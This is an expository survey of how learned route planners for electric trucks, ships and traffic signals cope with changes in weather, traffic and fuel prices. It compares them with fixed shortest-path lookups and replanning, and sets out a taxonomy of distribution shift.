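# Robustness of learned planners to changes in weather, traffic and fuel prices

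## Learned planners and the conditions they work in

A planner is a system that chooses a sequence of actions, such as road segments, speeds or refuelling stops, to reach a goal with little time, fuel or money. A learned planner makes these choices using a model trained on data or in simulation. Researchers have built learned planners for delivery trucks, cargo ships, aircraft and traffic lights. Weather, traffic, fuel prices and similar conditions, which these planners mostly cannot control, affect both the results of an action and the time, fuel or money it takes. A planner is robust to the extent that it still performs well when these conditions differ from those in its training.

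The shortest route is often the wrong one for an electric truck. A direct route past a charging station with a long queue can take longer than a detour past an empty one. In *Learning to Route Electric Trucks Under Operational Uncertainty*, Orfanoudakis, Li and colleagues (2026) model a fleet in which each truck has its own deliveries and a limited battery range, and all the trucks share a small number of charging ports. Each time a truck finishes driving, unloading or charging, the planner must send it somewhere or, if it is at a free port, decide how many hours it should charge.

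An ocean voyage has no roads to follow, so the planner picks a track as well as a speed. According to the chapter *Weather Routing* in Bowditch, the US government's navigation manual, the best track may be the safest, the fastest, the one that burns least fuel, or some mixture of these, and these aims conflict. Vaidheeswaran, Jayakody and colleagues (2025) train a model to plan routes in *Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning for Data-Driven Maritime Navigation*. They divide the Gulf of St. Lawrence into 8,687 hexagonal cells of about 36 square kilometres each. At every step, their planner picks a neighbouring cell and one of five speeds between 8 and 22 knots.

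A traffic signal also fits the definition. Its actions are phases, which *VissimRL* (2026) defines as sets of traffic movements that can proceed together without conflict, and its goal is to keep delay low. Kwesiga, Guin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control*, sort signals by how much they respond to traffic. Fixed-time signals follow a timetable that engineers drew up from past traffic counts. Actuated signals use detectors and simple rules to extend a green light when vehicles arrive and end it when they stop arriving. Adaptive signals, which include learned controllers, keep adjusting their timing to the traffic they observe or predict.

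### Whole routes and single steps

Some planners compute the whole route before the trip begins. *Hybrid Reinforcement Learning and Search for Flight Trajectory Planning* (2025) searches for a low-fuel route between an aircraft's origin and destination. In its weather model, the wind and temperature at each location are known with certainty. The simplest planner of this type is a static lookup, which finds the shortest path using costs fixed in advance. Standard algorithms do this very quickly, and the vehicle follows the path without revision.

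Other planners act one step at a time, using a policy, a rule that maps what the planner observes to its next action. The truck departs without a complete route. Its policy picks the first stop, and when the truck gets there, the policy picks the next one based on the current battery level, time and charging queues. A queue that has formed in the meantime can change the choice, but only if the policy's observations include queues.

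Replanning lies between the two. The planner computes a whole path, then recomputes it during the trip with updated costs. Ship routing services worked this way long before they used learned models. According to *Weather Routing*, the service recommends a route before sailing, follows the ship's progress, and recommends a diversion if the forecast along the track turns bad.

Whether a planner is learned is separate from whether it updates its decisions as conditions change. A neural network can output an entire route at once, and an actuated traffic signal acts step by step on rules that engineers wrote by hand. The benefit of checking road conditions again during a trip can therefore easily be mistaken for a benefit of learning.

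### The truck as a Markov decision process

The standard model of step-by-step decisions is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards.

The state is the information used to make the next decision. For the truck fleet, it includes each truck's battery charge and remaining deliveries, the time elapsed, the number of occupied ports and the queue at each charging station, and the base travel time and energy need of each link between stops. An action is a choice available in that state: driving to a delivery, driving to a charger, or charging for a whole number of hours from 1 to 12. Orfanoudakis and colleagues allow a drive only if the battery holds enough energy for it plus a safety margin.

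The transition probabilities, P(s′ | s, a), give the chance of landing in state s′ after taking action a in state s. They represent the uncertainty of the road. The truck may set off for a delivery with a known charge and arrive early with plenty left or late with very little. "Markov" refers to the assumption that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on how the truck got there. This assumption is less accurate when the state leaves out something important, such as a snowstorm over the next pass.

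The reward is a number that scores each step. In the truck model, it subtracts the time the step took, adds a bonus for each completed delivery, and subtracts a large penalty if a truck runs out of charge or gets stranded. The model is technically a semi-Markov decision process because the time between decisions varies (a drive may last one hour and a charging session six), but it has the same parts as an ordinary Markov decision process.

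The ship and the signal fit the same mould:

| | What the policy observes | What it chooses | What the reward counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck (Orfanoudakis and colleagues) | Battery charge, deliveries left, elapsed time, charger queues, base travel times and energy needs | Next delivery or charger, or hours of charging | Time taken, deliveries made, trucks stranded |
| Ship (Vaidheeswaran and colleagues) | Position, speed, wind direction, start and destination | Next cell and speed | Progress, use of busy sea lanes, fuel, time, exposure to strong wind |
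| Signal (Kwesiga and colleagues) | Vehicles in each lane, how long the current lights have been green | Next pair of phases | Delay of all vehicles on the approaches |

What the second column leaves out matters as much as what it lists. The truck policy observes base travel times but not the day's traffic. The ship policy observes wind direction but not wind strength, although the reward penalises winds above 10 metres per second.

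A policy, written π(a | s), gives the probability of choosing action a in state s. Following it from start to finish yields a series of rewards, and their sum is the return:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Both the ship study and the signal study set it to 0.99, so a reward 100 decisions away counts for about 37% of its full value. Because traffic and weather vary, the same policy earns different returns on different days. The goal is therefore to maximise the expected return, which is the average over all possible outcomes, weighted by their probability.

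Because expected return averages over outcomes, the best action can change with the probability of a bad trip, even when the map, truck and goal stay the same. Suppose a truck can drive straight to its delivery in three hours, or charge for an hour first and arrive after four. Each hour subtracts 1 point from the return, and running out of charge subtracts 50. If the direct drive carries a 5% risk of an empty battery, its expected return is −3 − 0.05 × 50 = −5.5. Charging first removes the risk and scores −4, which is better. At a 1% risk, the direct drive scores −3.5 and becomes the better choice. The two options break even at 2%. A policy trained at a 1% risk will still drive straight through at 5% unless something it observes distinguishes the two situations.

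### Training in a simulator

Reinforcement learning finds a policy by trial and error. The policy is usually a neural network that starts out choosing more or less at random. In the set-up of Kwesiga and colleagues, the network receives vehicle counts from SUMO, a widely used traffic simulator, and picks the next phases. SUMO moves the simulated cars forward until the next decision is due and reports the delay, which counts as a negative reward. This repeats until the end of the episode, which is one complete run of the simulation. A training algorithm then adjusts the network to make actions that turned out better than expected more probable and the others less so. A second network, the critic, provides the expected value by learning to estimate the return from each state. The algorithm here, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), also limits how far one update can move the policy, which keeps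 training stable. Training commonly takes thousands of episodes, which no city would allow at a real junction.

During training, the policy therefore encounters only the conditions its simulator produces. Vaidheeswaran and colleagues use hourly wind records for August 2024 and draw a random day from that month for each episode, so their planner trains on the full range of that month's winds but never on winter gales. Drawing random days this way is a narrow form of domain randomisation, in which each training episode uses new conditions drawn from a chosen range. *Realistic Curriculum Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous and Sustainable Marine Vessel Navigation* (2026) builds a simulator for part of the Indian Ocean from recorded ship tracks, and adds one model that generates changing sea conditions and another that predicts fuel use.

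### What weather, traffic and fuel prices change

Weather changes speed, fuel use and safety. *How Do Weather Events Affect Roads?*, from the US Federal Highway Administration (FHWA), reports that average freeway speed falls by 3 to 13% in light rain or snow and by 5 to 40% in heavy snow. In heavy snow, a drive that takes four hours in clear weather could therefore take anywhere from about four and a quarter hours to six hours forty minutes, so a planner that knows only that it will snow heavily cannot predict the arrival time precisely. Heavy rain also cuts the number of vehicles a freeway can carry by 10 to 30%, which can cause congestion. *Empirical Studies on Traffic Flow in Inclement Weather* notes that bad weather also raises fuel consumption. FHWA counts nearly 745,000 weather-related crashes a year in the United States between 2019 and 2023, about 12% of all crashes, with more than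 3,800 deaths a year.

At sea, wave height matters most. *Weather Routing* explains that waves from ahead slow a ship, while waves from behind speed it up slightly to a point and then slow it too. A 20-knot ship with heavy cargo on deck may have to slow down in waves that a similar ship with its cargo below could take at full speed. Vaidheeswaran and colleagues calculate fuel use with a simple formula whose main term grows with the cube of speed, so going from 11 to 22 knots multiplies that term by eight. A wind from dead ahead doubles the term compared with a wind from directly behind.

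Traffic mainly changes travel time. In the truck simulator, each link has a base travel time, and the actual time varies randomly around it, with a wider spread in rush hour. The simulator also raises energy use to reflect stop-and-go driving, so a trip that takes 20% longer than the base time uses about 10% more energy, before further random noise. Charging queues differ from road traffic because the fleet's own trucks help cause them. For a traffic signal controller, traffic is nearly the whole environment, and the number of vehicles and the mix of directions they take change with the hour, the day of the week and the season.

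A change in fuel price alters how much a tonne of fuel should count against an hour of time, but does not alter conditions on the road or at sea. The shipping line Maersk paid an average of $798 a tonne for fuel in the third quarter of 2026, up 49% from $537 a year earlier, according to Ship & Bunker's *Maersk Q3 Bunker Consumption Down 6.3% Year on Year* (2026). The Maritime Executive's *Surging Fuel Prices are Pushing Shipowners to Sails* (2026) calls the disruption behind this year's prices the largest in the history of the oil market.

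The cubic rule gives a rough idea of what such a rise should do to a ship's speed. Let an hour at sea cost c in crew, charter and cargo time, let the ship burn kv³ of fuel an hour at speed v, and let p be the fuel price. Dividing the hourly cost by the speed gives the cost per mile, c/v + pkv². It is lowest at

v = (c / 2pk)^(1/3)

If the fuel price p rises by 49% and nothing else changes, the cheapest speed falls by about 12%, say from 18 knots to just under 16. Real schedules and engines limit how far a ship can change its speed, but a higher fuel price still favours sailing more slowly.

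A learned planner makes that adjustment only if the price is part of its observations or its reward. Vaidheeswaran and colleagues train their ship policy on a reward with fixed weights for fuel and time, and the policy does not observe any price, so it would choose the same speeds at $537 and at $798. Orfanoudakis and colleagues leave charging prices out of the state because they assume the same price at every station, and no term of their reward depends on the cost of energy. *Tactical Decision Making for Autonomous Trucks by Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) instead bases its reward on the truck's total cost of operation, which can include a price directly.

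In the MDP, weather and traffic mostly alter the transitions, and fuel prices alter the reward. A policy might cope with one kind of change and fail badly under another, so calling a planner robust means little without specifying the kind of change.

Anyone considering a learned planner still has three questions to answer. The first is when a route computed in advance on fixed costs fails, and when it is good enough that nothing more is needed. The second is what counts as a distribution shift (roughly, a change in the process that generates the conditions a planner meets), and how researchers can measure the shift and the loss it causes. The third is how much training on randomised conditions helps once the weather, traffic or fuel prices change.

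## Why a fixed shortest path fails, and when it is good enough

The standard method for a static lookup dates from Dijkstra's *A Note on Two Problems in Connexion with Graphs* (1959). Its most important condition here, stated in the first sentence, is that "the length of each branch is given".

### How Dijkstra's algorithm works

The algorithm treats the map as junctions joined by roads, each with a cost that cannot be negative. For every junction, it stores the lowest cost found so far of getting there from the start. This is initially 0 for the start and infinity for every other junction. The algorithm picks the junction with the lowest cost that is not yet final, makes that cost final, and checks whether going through this junction gives any neighbour a lower-cost route from the start. It repeats this until the destination's cost is final.

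Suppose a truck must get from a depot to a port, with two towns, Upton and Marsh, in between:

| Road | Hours |
|---|---|
| Depot–Upton | 2 |
| Depot–Marsh | 5 |
| Upton–Marsh | 2 |
| Upton–port | 7 |
| Marsh–port | 3 |

The direct drive from the depot takes 2 hours to Upton and 5 to Marsh. Upton's time is the lower of the two, so the algorithm makes it final. Marsh is 2 + 2 = 4 hours away through Upton, instead of 5, and the port is 2 + 7 = 9 hours away. Marsh's time of 4 hours becomes final next. The port is 4 + 3 = 7 hours away through Marsh, instead of 9, so the best route runs from the depot through Upton and Marsh to the port and takes 7 hours. The algorithm could make Upton's time final early because any other route there would first pass through a junction at least 2 hours from the depot, and more driving never makes a trip shorter.

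For the costs it receives, then, the algorithm always returns a best path. A static lookup fails when those costs are wrong for the trip, or when the lowest total cost is the wrong thing to look for. Replanning during the trip repairs some of these failures:

| What goes wrong | Example | Does replanning repair it? |
|---|---|---|
| Costs are out of date | Snow has slowed a road | Yes, if the news arrives before the vehicle commits itself |
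| Costs depend on departure time | A road is clear now but jammed an hour later | Partly, because current costs are not future costs |
| A road turns out to be blocked | The driver finds a closed pass | It finds a way round, but does not avoid the risk beforehand |
| A deadline matters | The fastest route on average is often late | Only if the planner also changes what it optimises |
| The best choice lies outside the path | Driving more slowly would save money | No |

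### Outdated costs and the two-route example

If snow raises the travel time on the Upton–Marsh road from 2 hours to 5, the stored route takes 10 hours, while driving straight from the depot to Marsh and on to the port takes 8. A planner that gets the snow report only when the truck is at Upton can replan from there and send it directly to the port, for a total of 9 hours. This saves one of the two lost hours, but not the other, because the truck has already driven to Upton. If the report had come before departure, a fresh lookup would have saved both.

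Pham, Sharath and colleagues (2025) point out that classical search methods have worked well on networks with static costs, but travel times on real roads vary. Their simulations suggest that a router trained by reinforcement learning can learn the changing costs from experience. Rerunning a classical search can also account for changing costs, as long as someone measures them.

Fuel prices go out of date in the same way, but a new price changes the best route only under certain conditions. Suppose route A takes 10 hours and 300 litres of fuel, route B reaches the same place in 12 hours with 240 litres, and each hour costs $40 in wages and vehicle time.

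| Fuel price per litre | Route A | Route B | Cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.00 | $400 + $300 = $700 | $480 + $240 = $720 | A |
| $1.80 | $400 + $540 = $940 | $480 + $432 = $912 | B |

Route B costs $80 more in time than route A but saves 60 litres of fuel, so the two routes cost the same when fuel is about $1.33 a litre. Above that price B is cheaper, but a planner that stored its route costs when fuel was $1.00 a litre will keep choosing A however high the price rises.

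If fuel were the only cost, its price would not affect the choice of route. Route A would cost 300p and route B 240p, so B would be cheaper at every price p. The choice also stays the same when every cost rises by the same proportion. If the hourly cost also rose by 80%, to $72, A would cost $1,260 and B $1,296, so A would still be cheaper. A rise in the fuel price can change the route only when the planner is trading fuel against something whose cost has risen by a smaller proportion.

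Even then the loss can be small. At $1.80 a litre, staying on A wastes $28, about 3% of the cost of B. At $1.40 it wastes only $4. This extra cost, compared with the best route at the actual price, is called regret. It is zero at the switching price and grows by 60 cents for each cent per litre above that, so a lookup that uses a slightly stale price gives the wrong route mainly when the two routes cost nearly the same.

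### Costs that depend on departure time

A road can be clear when a truck sets out and jammed by the time it gets there. For a trip to one destination, the planner can account for this by storing a travel time for each road at each time of day. Dijkstra's algorithm then looks up each road at the time the truck would reach it. It still finds the fastest path, provided that leaving later never means arriving earlier. The planner doesn't need to replan if traffic follows the stored pattern that day.

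Delivery rounds are much harder, because the planner must also choose the order of the stops. The travelling salesman problem asks for the quickest tour that visits every place once and returns to the start. In *Neural Combinatorial Optimization for Time-Dependent Traveling Salesman Problem*, Yang and Fan (2025) study the version in which travel times vary with departure time. They begin with an example of four places, A, B, C and D, at the corners of a square. Each side always takes 2 units of time to travel, and each diagonal takes 1 + t, where t is the time at which the vehicle sets off along it.

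At time 0 both diagonals take 1 unit, so a static planner uses both. Its tour, A–C–D–B–A, should take 1 + 2 + 1 + 2 = 6. But the vehicle reaches the second diagonal at time 3, when it takes 4 units, so the tour takes 9. Driving round the outside of the square takes 8, the shortest possible time.

Replanning after the first move cannot improve this tour. Once the vehicle has driven the first diagonal to C, both ways of finishing use the other diagonal at time 3 and end at time 9. Avoiding that mistaken first move requires travel times for later in the day.

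Yang and Fan analysed travel times from 12 cities, including Beijing, London, Nairobi and New York. In about half of their randomly generated delivery rounds, the best tour was the same whether or not travel times varied. Roughly a fifth of the rounds accounted for more than 80% of the time saved by time-aware planning. A planner that ignores changes in travel time can therefore score well on average, because timing hardly matters in most rounds, even though it matters a lot in a minority of them.

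They then trained a neural network that takes as input the travel times between all pairs of places at all times, and builds a tour stop by stop while keeping track of the clock. They tested it on 10,000 rounds for each city and size, and on two filtered groups, one of rounds in which time-aware planning saves nothing and one of rounds in which it saves more than 3%. The table gives the optimality gap, the percentage by which a tour takes longer than the best known one. The static planner is an exact method that finds the best tour for fixed travel times.

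| City and number of places | All rounds: static | All rounds: network | Saving over 3%: static | Saving over 3%: network | No saving: network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing, 10 | 4.43 | 1.60 | 9.46 | 1.70 | 1.42 |
| Lyon, 10 | 0.66 | 0.87 | 4.68 | 1.25 | 0.72 |
| Nairobi, 10 | 1.32 | 0.28 | 4.76 | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| London, 10 | 0.25 | 0.43 | 3.20 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| Beijing, 20 | 4.52 | 3.14 | 6.94 | 3.32 | 2.75 |
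| Lyon, 20 | 0.48 | 1.83 | 3.92 | 2.03 | 1.75 |
| Nairobi, 20 | 1.67 | 2.85 | 4.61 | 3.66 | 3.14 |
| London, 20 | 0.61 | 0.30 | 3.31 | 0.10 | 0.33 |

In rounds where timing matters, the network beats the static planner in all eight settings, usually by a wide margin. Over all rounds, it loses in four of the eight, because the static planner is perfect by definition when timing saves nothing, while the network still makes small mistakes. Yang and Fan attribute these mistakes to the training method, which makes it harder for the network to learn the layout of the stops.

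The improved version adds a second network trained on static problems, keeps whichever network's tour is quicker at the actual travel times, and then makes two passes of small repairs, such as swapping stops. This brings the average gap over all rounds below 1% in every setting, and to at most 1.34% where timing matters.

The improved network's accuracy comes largely from having the right travel times, and its main advantage is speed. Simulated annealing, a decades-old search method that tries random changes to a tour, also reached gaps below 1% in all eight settings once it had the same time-dependent travel times. However, it took 3,492 seconds on the 20-place Beijing rounds, compared with 108 for the improved network.

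All these planners also received the whole day's travel times in advance, so the tests involve only predictable variation. The only real change in conditions was a change of city. When Yang and Fan applied the Beijing-trained network to Lyon without further training, its 10-place tours took about 4% longer on average than the best static tours. Ten rounds of extra training on Lyon cut the gap to about 1%.

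### A static optimiser beats a learned policy in Milan

Angioni's (2026) doctoral thesis, *Neural Combinatorial Optimization for the Context-Aware Traveling Salesman Problem*, tests a policy that chooses each stop only after reaching the previous one. The policy observes current traffic, the time, the weather and whether the day is a workday or a weekend.

A test with three places shows what a learned policy can gain. The tour A–B–C–A looks best, at 10 + 10 + 20 = 40. On workdays, though, the travel time from B to C rises to 40 as soon as the vehicle has made its first move, so the tour takes 70, while the reverse direction takes 60. The static planners took 70 on workdays. So did a planner that picked the nearest remaining stop after every visit, because C was the only stop left when the jam appeared. The learned policy had learned in training that workdays bring the jam, and it took 60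 on workdays and 40 at weekends.

This gain comes from anticipation, and it depends on the policy observing the type of day. A conventional optimiser with a separate table of travel times for workdays would find the same tour, so learning helps most when no such table exists.

The larger test used SUMO, the traffic simulator, on a road network from a suburban part of Milan with 566 junctions. Each round had a depot and nine customers. The planners chose only the order of the customers, and SUMO used Dijkstra's algorithm on current traffic to find the roads between them. After about 48 hours of training, Angioni compared the policy with conventional methods on 100 new rounds:

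| Planner | Average time in minutes |
|---|---|
| Exact optimiser, travel times on empty roads | 23.62 |
| Exact optimiser, travel times at departure | 24.02 |
| Learned policy | 26.17 |
| Simple tour improved by swapping segments, travel times at departure | 26.18 |
| Nearest remaining customer, chosen afresh at every stop | 26.88 |

The best planner ignored traffic. The learned policy took about 11% longer and, in 100 comparisons with the optimiser that used travel times at departure, lost 82, won 15 and tied 3.

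Angioni gives several reasons why the learned policy lost to the static tour. The rounds lasted only 20 to 30 minutes, and the simulated traffic changed little in that time, so the policy had little to anticipate. With only ten places, an exact optimiser can find the best order in under two seconds, while neural networks fall short of the best tours on small problems. The policy was still improving when training stopped. Attempts to add more traffic caused gridlock in the simulator, which made training unstable. The result is therefore good evidence that a learned policy can lose to a static tour when traffic doesn't change sharply during a round, but weak evidence about cities where it does.

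More surprisingly, the optimiser with fresher data lost. Angioni attributes this to mostly light traffic, in which readings taken at departure added noise to otherwise sound travel times. Using those readings made results 2.43% worse on rainy days and 0.92% worse on clear ones. Replanning carries the same risk, because a planner that reacts to every momentary reading can leave a good route to avoid a slowdown that clears before the vehicle gets there.

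### Blocked roads and the Canadian traveller problem

In the earlier example of the truck going to the port, suppose that snow may have closed the road from Marsh. The driver can find out only by going to Marsh. If the road is open, the trip takes 7 hours. If it is closed, the driver must go back to Upton and take the direct road, so the trip takes 2 + 2 + 2 + 7 = 13 hours. If the driver instead takes the direct road on first reaching Upton, the trip is certain to take 9 hours.

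If the road is closed with probability q, the route through Marsh takes 7 + 6q hours on average. This is less than the other route's 9 hours only if q is below one third. Ordinary replanning treats a road as open until the driver finds it closed, so the truck goes to Marsh however likely the snow is. If the road turns out to be closed, replanning finds the best way back, but the trip still takes four hours longer than the 9-hour route.

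In the Canadian traveller's problem, which Papadimitriou and Yannakakis named in 1991, a traveller has a map but learns whether snow has blocked a road only on reaching one of its ends. They treated it as a game against a malicious opponent who controls the weather, and asked for a strategy that keeps the trip within a given multiple of the shortest open path. They proved that finding such a strategy is PSPACE-complete, which makes it at least as hard as the travelling salesman problem. Fried, Shimony and colleagues, in *Complexity of Canadian traveler problem variants*, later proved that the version in which each road has a known probability of being blocked is also PSPACE-complete.

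The problem is difficult because a full strategy needs a decision for every combination of roads that the traveller might remember finding open or closed. With 20 uncertain roads, each open, closed or not yet seen, there are about 3.5 billion combinations for every junction. Researchers therefore also study easier versions. *Tight asymptotic competitive ratio for the Canadian Traveller Problem on unit-weighted grids* (2026), for example, limits the number of blocked roads to k and analyses the worst case.

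In practice, many strategies replan. According to *Optimal UGV-UAV Cooperative Partitioning and Inspection of Shortest Paths* (2026), they delete each blocked road from the map when it is discovered and recompute the shortest path from the vehicle's current position.

Nikolova and Karger (2008), in *Route Planning under Uncertainty*, show how badly replanning can do even when it takes the probabilities into account. Their example planner replaces every unknown cost with its average and then follows the shortest path. Suppose a direct road costs slightly less than 0.5, and the alternative is a zero-cost road to a junction where ten parallel roads lead to the destination, each costing 0 or 1 with equal probability. The planner estimates the cost of each parallel road as 0.5, so it takes the direct road. But a traveller at the junction can see all ten costs and choose a road that costs 0, unless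 all ten cost 1, which has a probability of 1 in 1,024. The direct road therefore costs about 500 times as much as the alternative does on average, and the ratio doubles with each parallel road added.

A better rule estimates what the rest of the trip will cost if the traveller can choose the lowest-cost route once the costs are known. Nikolova and Karger tested both rules on one-way street grids with 5 to 50 junctions a side, averaging 1,000 trips for each. The rule based on average costs did poorly. All routes forward on such a grid have the same number of streets and therefore the same average cost, so the rule picks the next street with the lower cost. The better rule favours junctions with more ways onward and came close to the best possible policy. It did almost as well when it estimated the remaining cost from only ten random samples of the street costs.

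A planner can allow for blockages without solving the full problem if it has reasonable probabilities for them. It can also take a detour to see which roads are blocked. In *Navigating in Uncertain Environments with Heterogeneous Visibility* (2026), some places offer a view of more roads than others, and a detour to one of them can save more distance than it adds. Plain replanning never takes such a detour, because on its current map the detour only adds distance.

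### Deadlines and on-time arrival

Someone driving to catch a flight cares more about the chance of being late than about the average travel time. Suppose one route takes 60 minutes on average with a standard deviation of 5, and another takes 55 minutes with a standard deviation of 20. If travel times follow a normal distribution and the driver has 70 minutes, the slower route arrives on time about 98% of the time and the faster one only about 77%. If the driver has just 50 minutes, the chances are about 2% and 40%, so the less predictable route is the better choice.

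A lookup on average times picks the 55-minute route in both cases. Replanning more often does not correct this if each new path still minimises average time. In *Maximizing the Probability of Arriving on Time*, Cao, Guo and colleagues explain why the usual methods cannot simply switch from minimising average time to maximising the chance of meeting a deadline. Dijkstra's algorithm relies on the best path from a junction being the same however the driver got there. With a deadline, the best path also depends on how much time is left. A driver with plenty of time should take the reliable road, while one who is running late may need to risk a less predictable one.

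They solve this by making the remaining time part of the state, so being at a junction with 20 minutes left is a different state from being there with 10. The reward is 1 for arriving on time and 0 otherwise, with no discounting, so the value the planner learns for each choice is the probability of arriving on time. Because remaining time can take any value, the planner estimates these probabilities with a neural network instead of storing them in a table.

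The policy in *Learning Graph-Indexed Trajectory Patterns for Stochastic On-Time Arrival Routing* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) observes the vehicle's position, destination and remaining time, as well as which roads it has driven and how long each one took. This history can help when delays are correlated, because a slow first road is then evidence about the roads ahead.

One experiment isolated the effect in a network of five junctions, where two routes share their first road. The travel time on that road is correlated with the travel time on one of the two branches after it. Using the first road's travel time to choose a branch raised on-time arrival from 49.9% to 52.9%. Shuffling the histories or making the road times independent eliminated the gain.

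The main tests used the road layouts of Sioux Falls, with 24 junctions and 76 one-way links, and Anaheim, with 416 junctions and 914 links. The travel times were simulated and correlated. Wang and colleagues used Dijkstra's algorithm to find the path with the lowest average time, and set deadlines at 95%, 100% and 105% of that time. They compared their policy with six other planners designed for deadlines or uncertain travel times:

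| Network | Deadline | History-aware policy | Best rival | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sioux Falls | 95% | 43.09% | 40.19% | 2.90 |
| Sioux Falls | 100% | 52.66% | 49.84% | 2.82 |
| Sioux Falls | 105% | 67.03% | 63.76% | 3.27 |
| Anaheim | 95% | 30.21% | 29.85% | 0.36 |
| Anaheim | 100% | 54.39% | 53.35% | 1.04 |
| Anaheim | 105% | 79.56% | 78.99% | 0.57 |

The results at the 100% deadline allow a rough comparison with a fixed shortest path, which is not among the six rival methods. The simulated times follow a symmetric normal distribution, so a vehicle that stays on Dijkstra's path should meet this deadline, the path's average time, in about half of all trips. By this estimate, the history-aware policy beats the fixed path by roughly 3 percentage points in Sioux Falls and 4 in Anaheim. The six rivals scored between 48.6% and 49.9% in Sioux Falls, no better than the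 estimate for the fixed path.

The history-aware part of the model also accounts for little of the gain. When Wang and colleagues removed it, on-time arrival in Sioux Falls fell by only 0.2 to 0.4 points, which left about nine tenths of the lead over the best rival. The test trips came from the same distribution as the training trips, so the results show that the policy handles random delays of a familiar kind, but not how it performs when delays become longer or correlated in a new way.

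### Choices outside the path

The stored cost of each road is based on an assumed speed. In the two-route example, route A takes 10 hours and 300 litres. Suppose the vehicle's fuel use follows the cubic rule for ships, so that the fuel for a given distance grows with the square of speed. Taking 12 hours over route A would then cut its fuel to 300 × (10/12)² ≈ 208 litres. The trip would cost $855 at $1.80 a litre and $688 at $1.00, less than either option in the table at both prices. Replanning would not find this slower trip, because the lookup only compares the two routes at their assumed speeds.

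The planner can include such choices by enlarging the map. It can give each road several versions, one for each speed, or treat a junction reached with half a tank as a separate place from the same junction reached with a full tank. Dijkstra's algorithm then works as before. A network of 1,000 junctions with 20 fuel levels and 24 departure hours has 480,000 such places, which is still easy for a computer. Refuelling at stations whose future prices are uncertain is harder, because the right purchase now depends on those prices.

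### When a static lookup is enough

The size of the errors in the stored costs gives a first answer. Suppose that every road's actual cost lies within a fraction ε of its stored cost, in either direction. The path from the lookup then costs at most

(1 + ε) / (1 − ε)

times as much as the best path. The chosen path can turn out at most 1 + ε times its stored cost, and no other path had a lower stored cost or can turn out below 1 − ε times it. With errors of up to 5%, the loss is at most about 11%, and with errors of up to 10%, at most about 22%. These limits are reached only if every road on the chosen path gets worse while every road on a rival path gets better. Weather and fuel prices usually push many roads in the same direction, so the actual loss is normally far smaller.

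The stored route's lead over the second-best route gives a more precise test. If the stored route is an hour faster than any other, it stays the best until its delays exceed those on another route by more than an hour. An operator can check this by running the lookup on costs recorded on past days, counting how often the best route changes and measuring how much time or money the stored route would have lost. Half of the rounds in Yang and Fan's 12 cities would show no change. For the rest, the distribution of losses matters more than the average, since a few bad rounds can account for most of the total loss.

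A static lookup is therefore a sound choice for a short trip when costs change slowly, one route is clearly best, there is no strict deadline, and detours around closed roads add little cost. If costs follow a known daily pattern, a lookup with hourly travel times is usually enough. If they change between trips, repeating the lookup before each departure is usually enough. A learned planner is most useful when early choices are hard to undo and the planner can observe signs of future conditions, or when there are too many stops for an exact optimiser to finish in time. It should have to outperform a lookup that uses the best available costs, not just one that uses an outdated map.

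## What counts as a distribution shift for a planner

Researchers use "distribution shift" to describe several different problems, such as weather that has changed since training, an updated policy that now sends trucks to unfamiliar towns, or a stored dataset that contains few winter trips. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) defines the term in a way that separates these problems. The definition compares the process that generates a planner's experience in two situations, usually before and after some change, while holding the policy's trained parameters fixed. There is a distribution shift if the process differs, but not if only the data differ.

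### The five components of a step

To the state s, action a, next state s′ and reward r of a Markov decision process, Wibowo and colleagues add an observation o, which is what the planner receives about the state. For an electric truck, it might come from a sensor that counts the trucks waiting at a charger. They write the probability of the whole step as a product:

p(s, o, a, s′, r) = p(s) × p(o | s) × p(a | s, o) × p(s′ | s, a) × p(r | s, a, s′)

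The last two factors leave out the observation because it affects the outcome only through the action. A faulty sensor can send the truck to a crowded charger, but it does not lengthen the queue there.

A distribution shift is a difference in this joint distribution between the two situations:

p_before(s, o, a, s′, r) ≠ p_after(s, o, a, s′, r)

Each factor comes from its own mechanism, so a shift is a change in at least one of five components. The table lists them in the order they appear in the formula.

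| Component | Example of a change |
|---|---|
| Initial state | The company moves its depot, so trips start somewhere else |
| Observation mechanism | A charger's sensor starts to miss some of the waiting trucks |
| Policy implementation | An engineer compresses the network to fit an on-board computer, which rounds two nearly equal scores to a tie and picks the other stop |
| Transition dynamics | Roadworks make the same drive take longer |
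| Reward mechanism | Customers start to charge for late deliveries |

The initial state is a separate component only at the start of an episode, because every later state results from the transition before it. If roadworks force trucks through new towns, the trucks reach unfamiliar states because the transitions have changed.

Traffic signals show why the observation needs its own component. *Robustness of Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control under Incidents* (2025) lists accidents and sensor failures as separate sources of uncertainty. An accident that blocks a lane is a transition shift, because fewer cars clear the junction on a green light. A broken detector changes only the car count that the controller receives. *Forecasting in Offline Reinforcement Learning for Non-stationary Environments* (2025) notes that imperfect perception can make conditions seem to change while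 the physics stays the same.

Whether a disturbance changes the policy implementation or the transitions depends on how researchers define the action. *Learning and Dynamic Route Recommendation Under Unknown Traveler Compliance and Road Conditions* (Guo, Shen and colleagues, 2026) models an evacuation in which a planner recommends routes and travellers either follow the advice or take a default route. Travellers might become less willing to comply. If the action is the recommendation, this changes the transitions, because the same advice now puts different numbers of cars on each road. If the action is the route that people drive, it changes the policy implementation, which is how the planner's choice becomes an executed action.

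Wibowo and colleagues treat the policy's choice as the action, so they class random noise added to it afterwards as a transition shift. *RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of robust reinforcement learning methods, classes the same kind of noise as an action shift. Two studies can therefore test the same disturbance under different names. *RobustRLlib* also has a separate category for delays, which would cover a planner that receives traffic readings ten minutes late.

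### Changes before and during operation

A planner faces out-of-distribution (OOD) conditions when deployment differs from training. Kwesiga and colleagues trained a signal controller on one pattern of trips through a junction. The controller performed well on similar patterns but less well on very different ones. The pattern determines which cars arrive at each step, so changing it is a transition shift.

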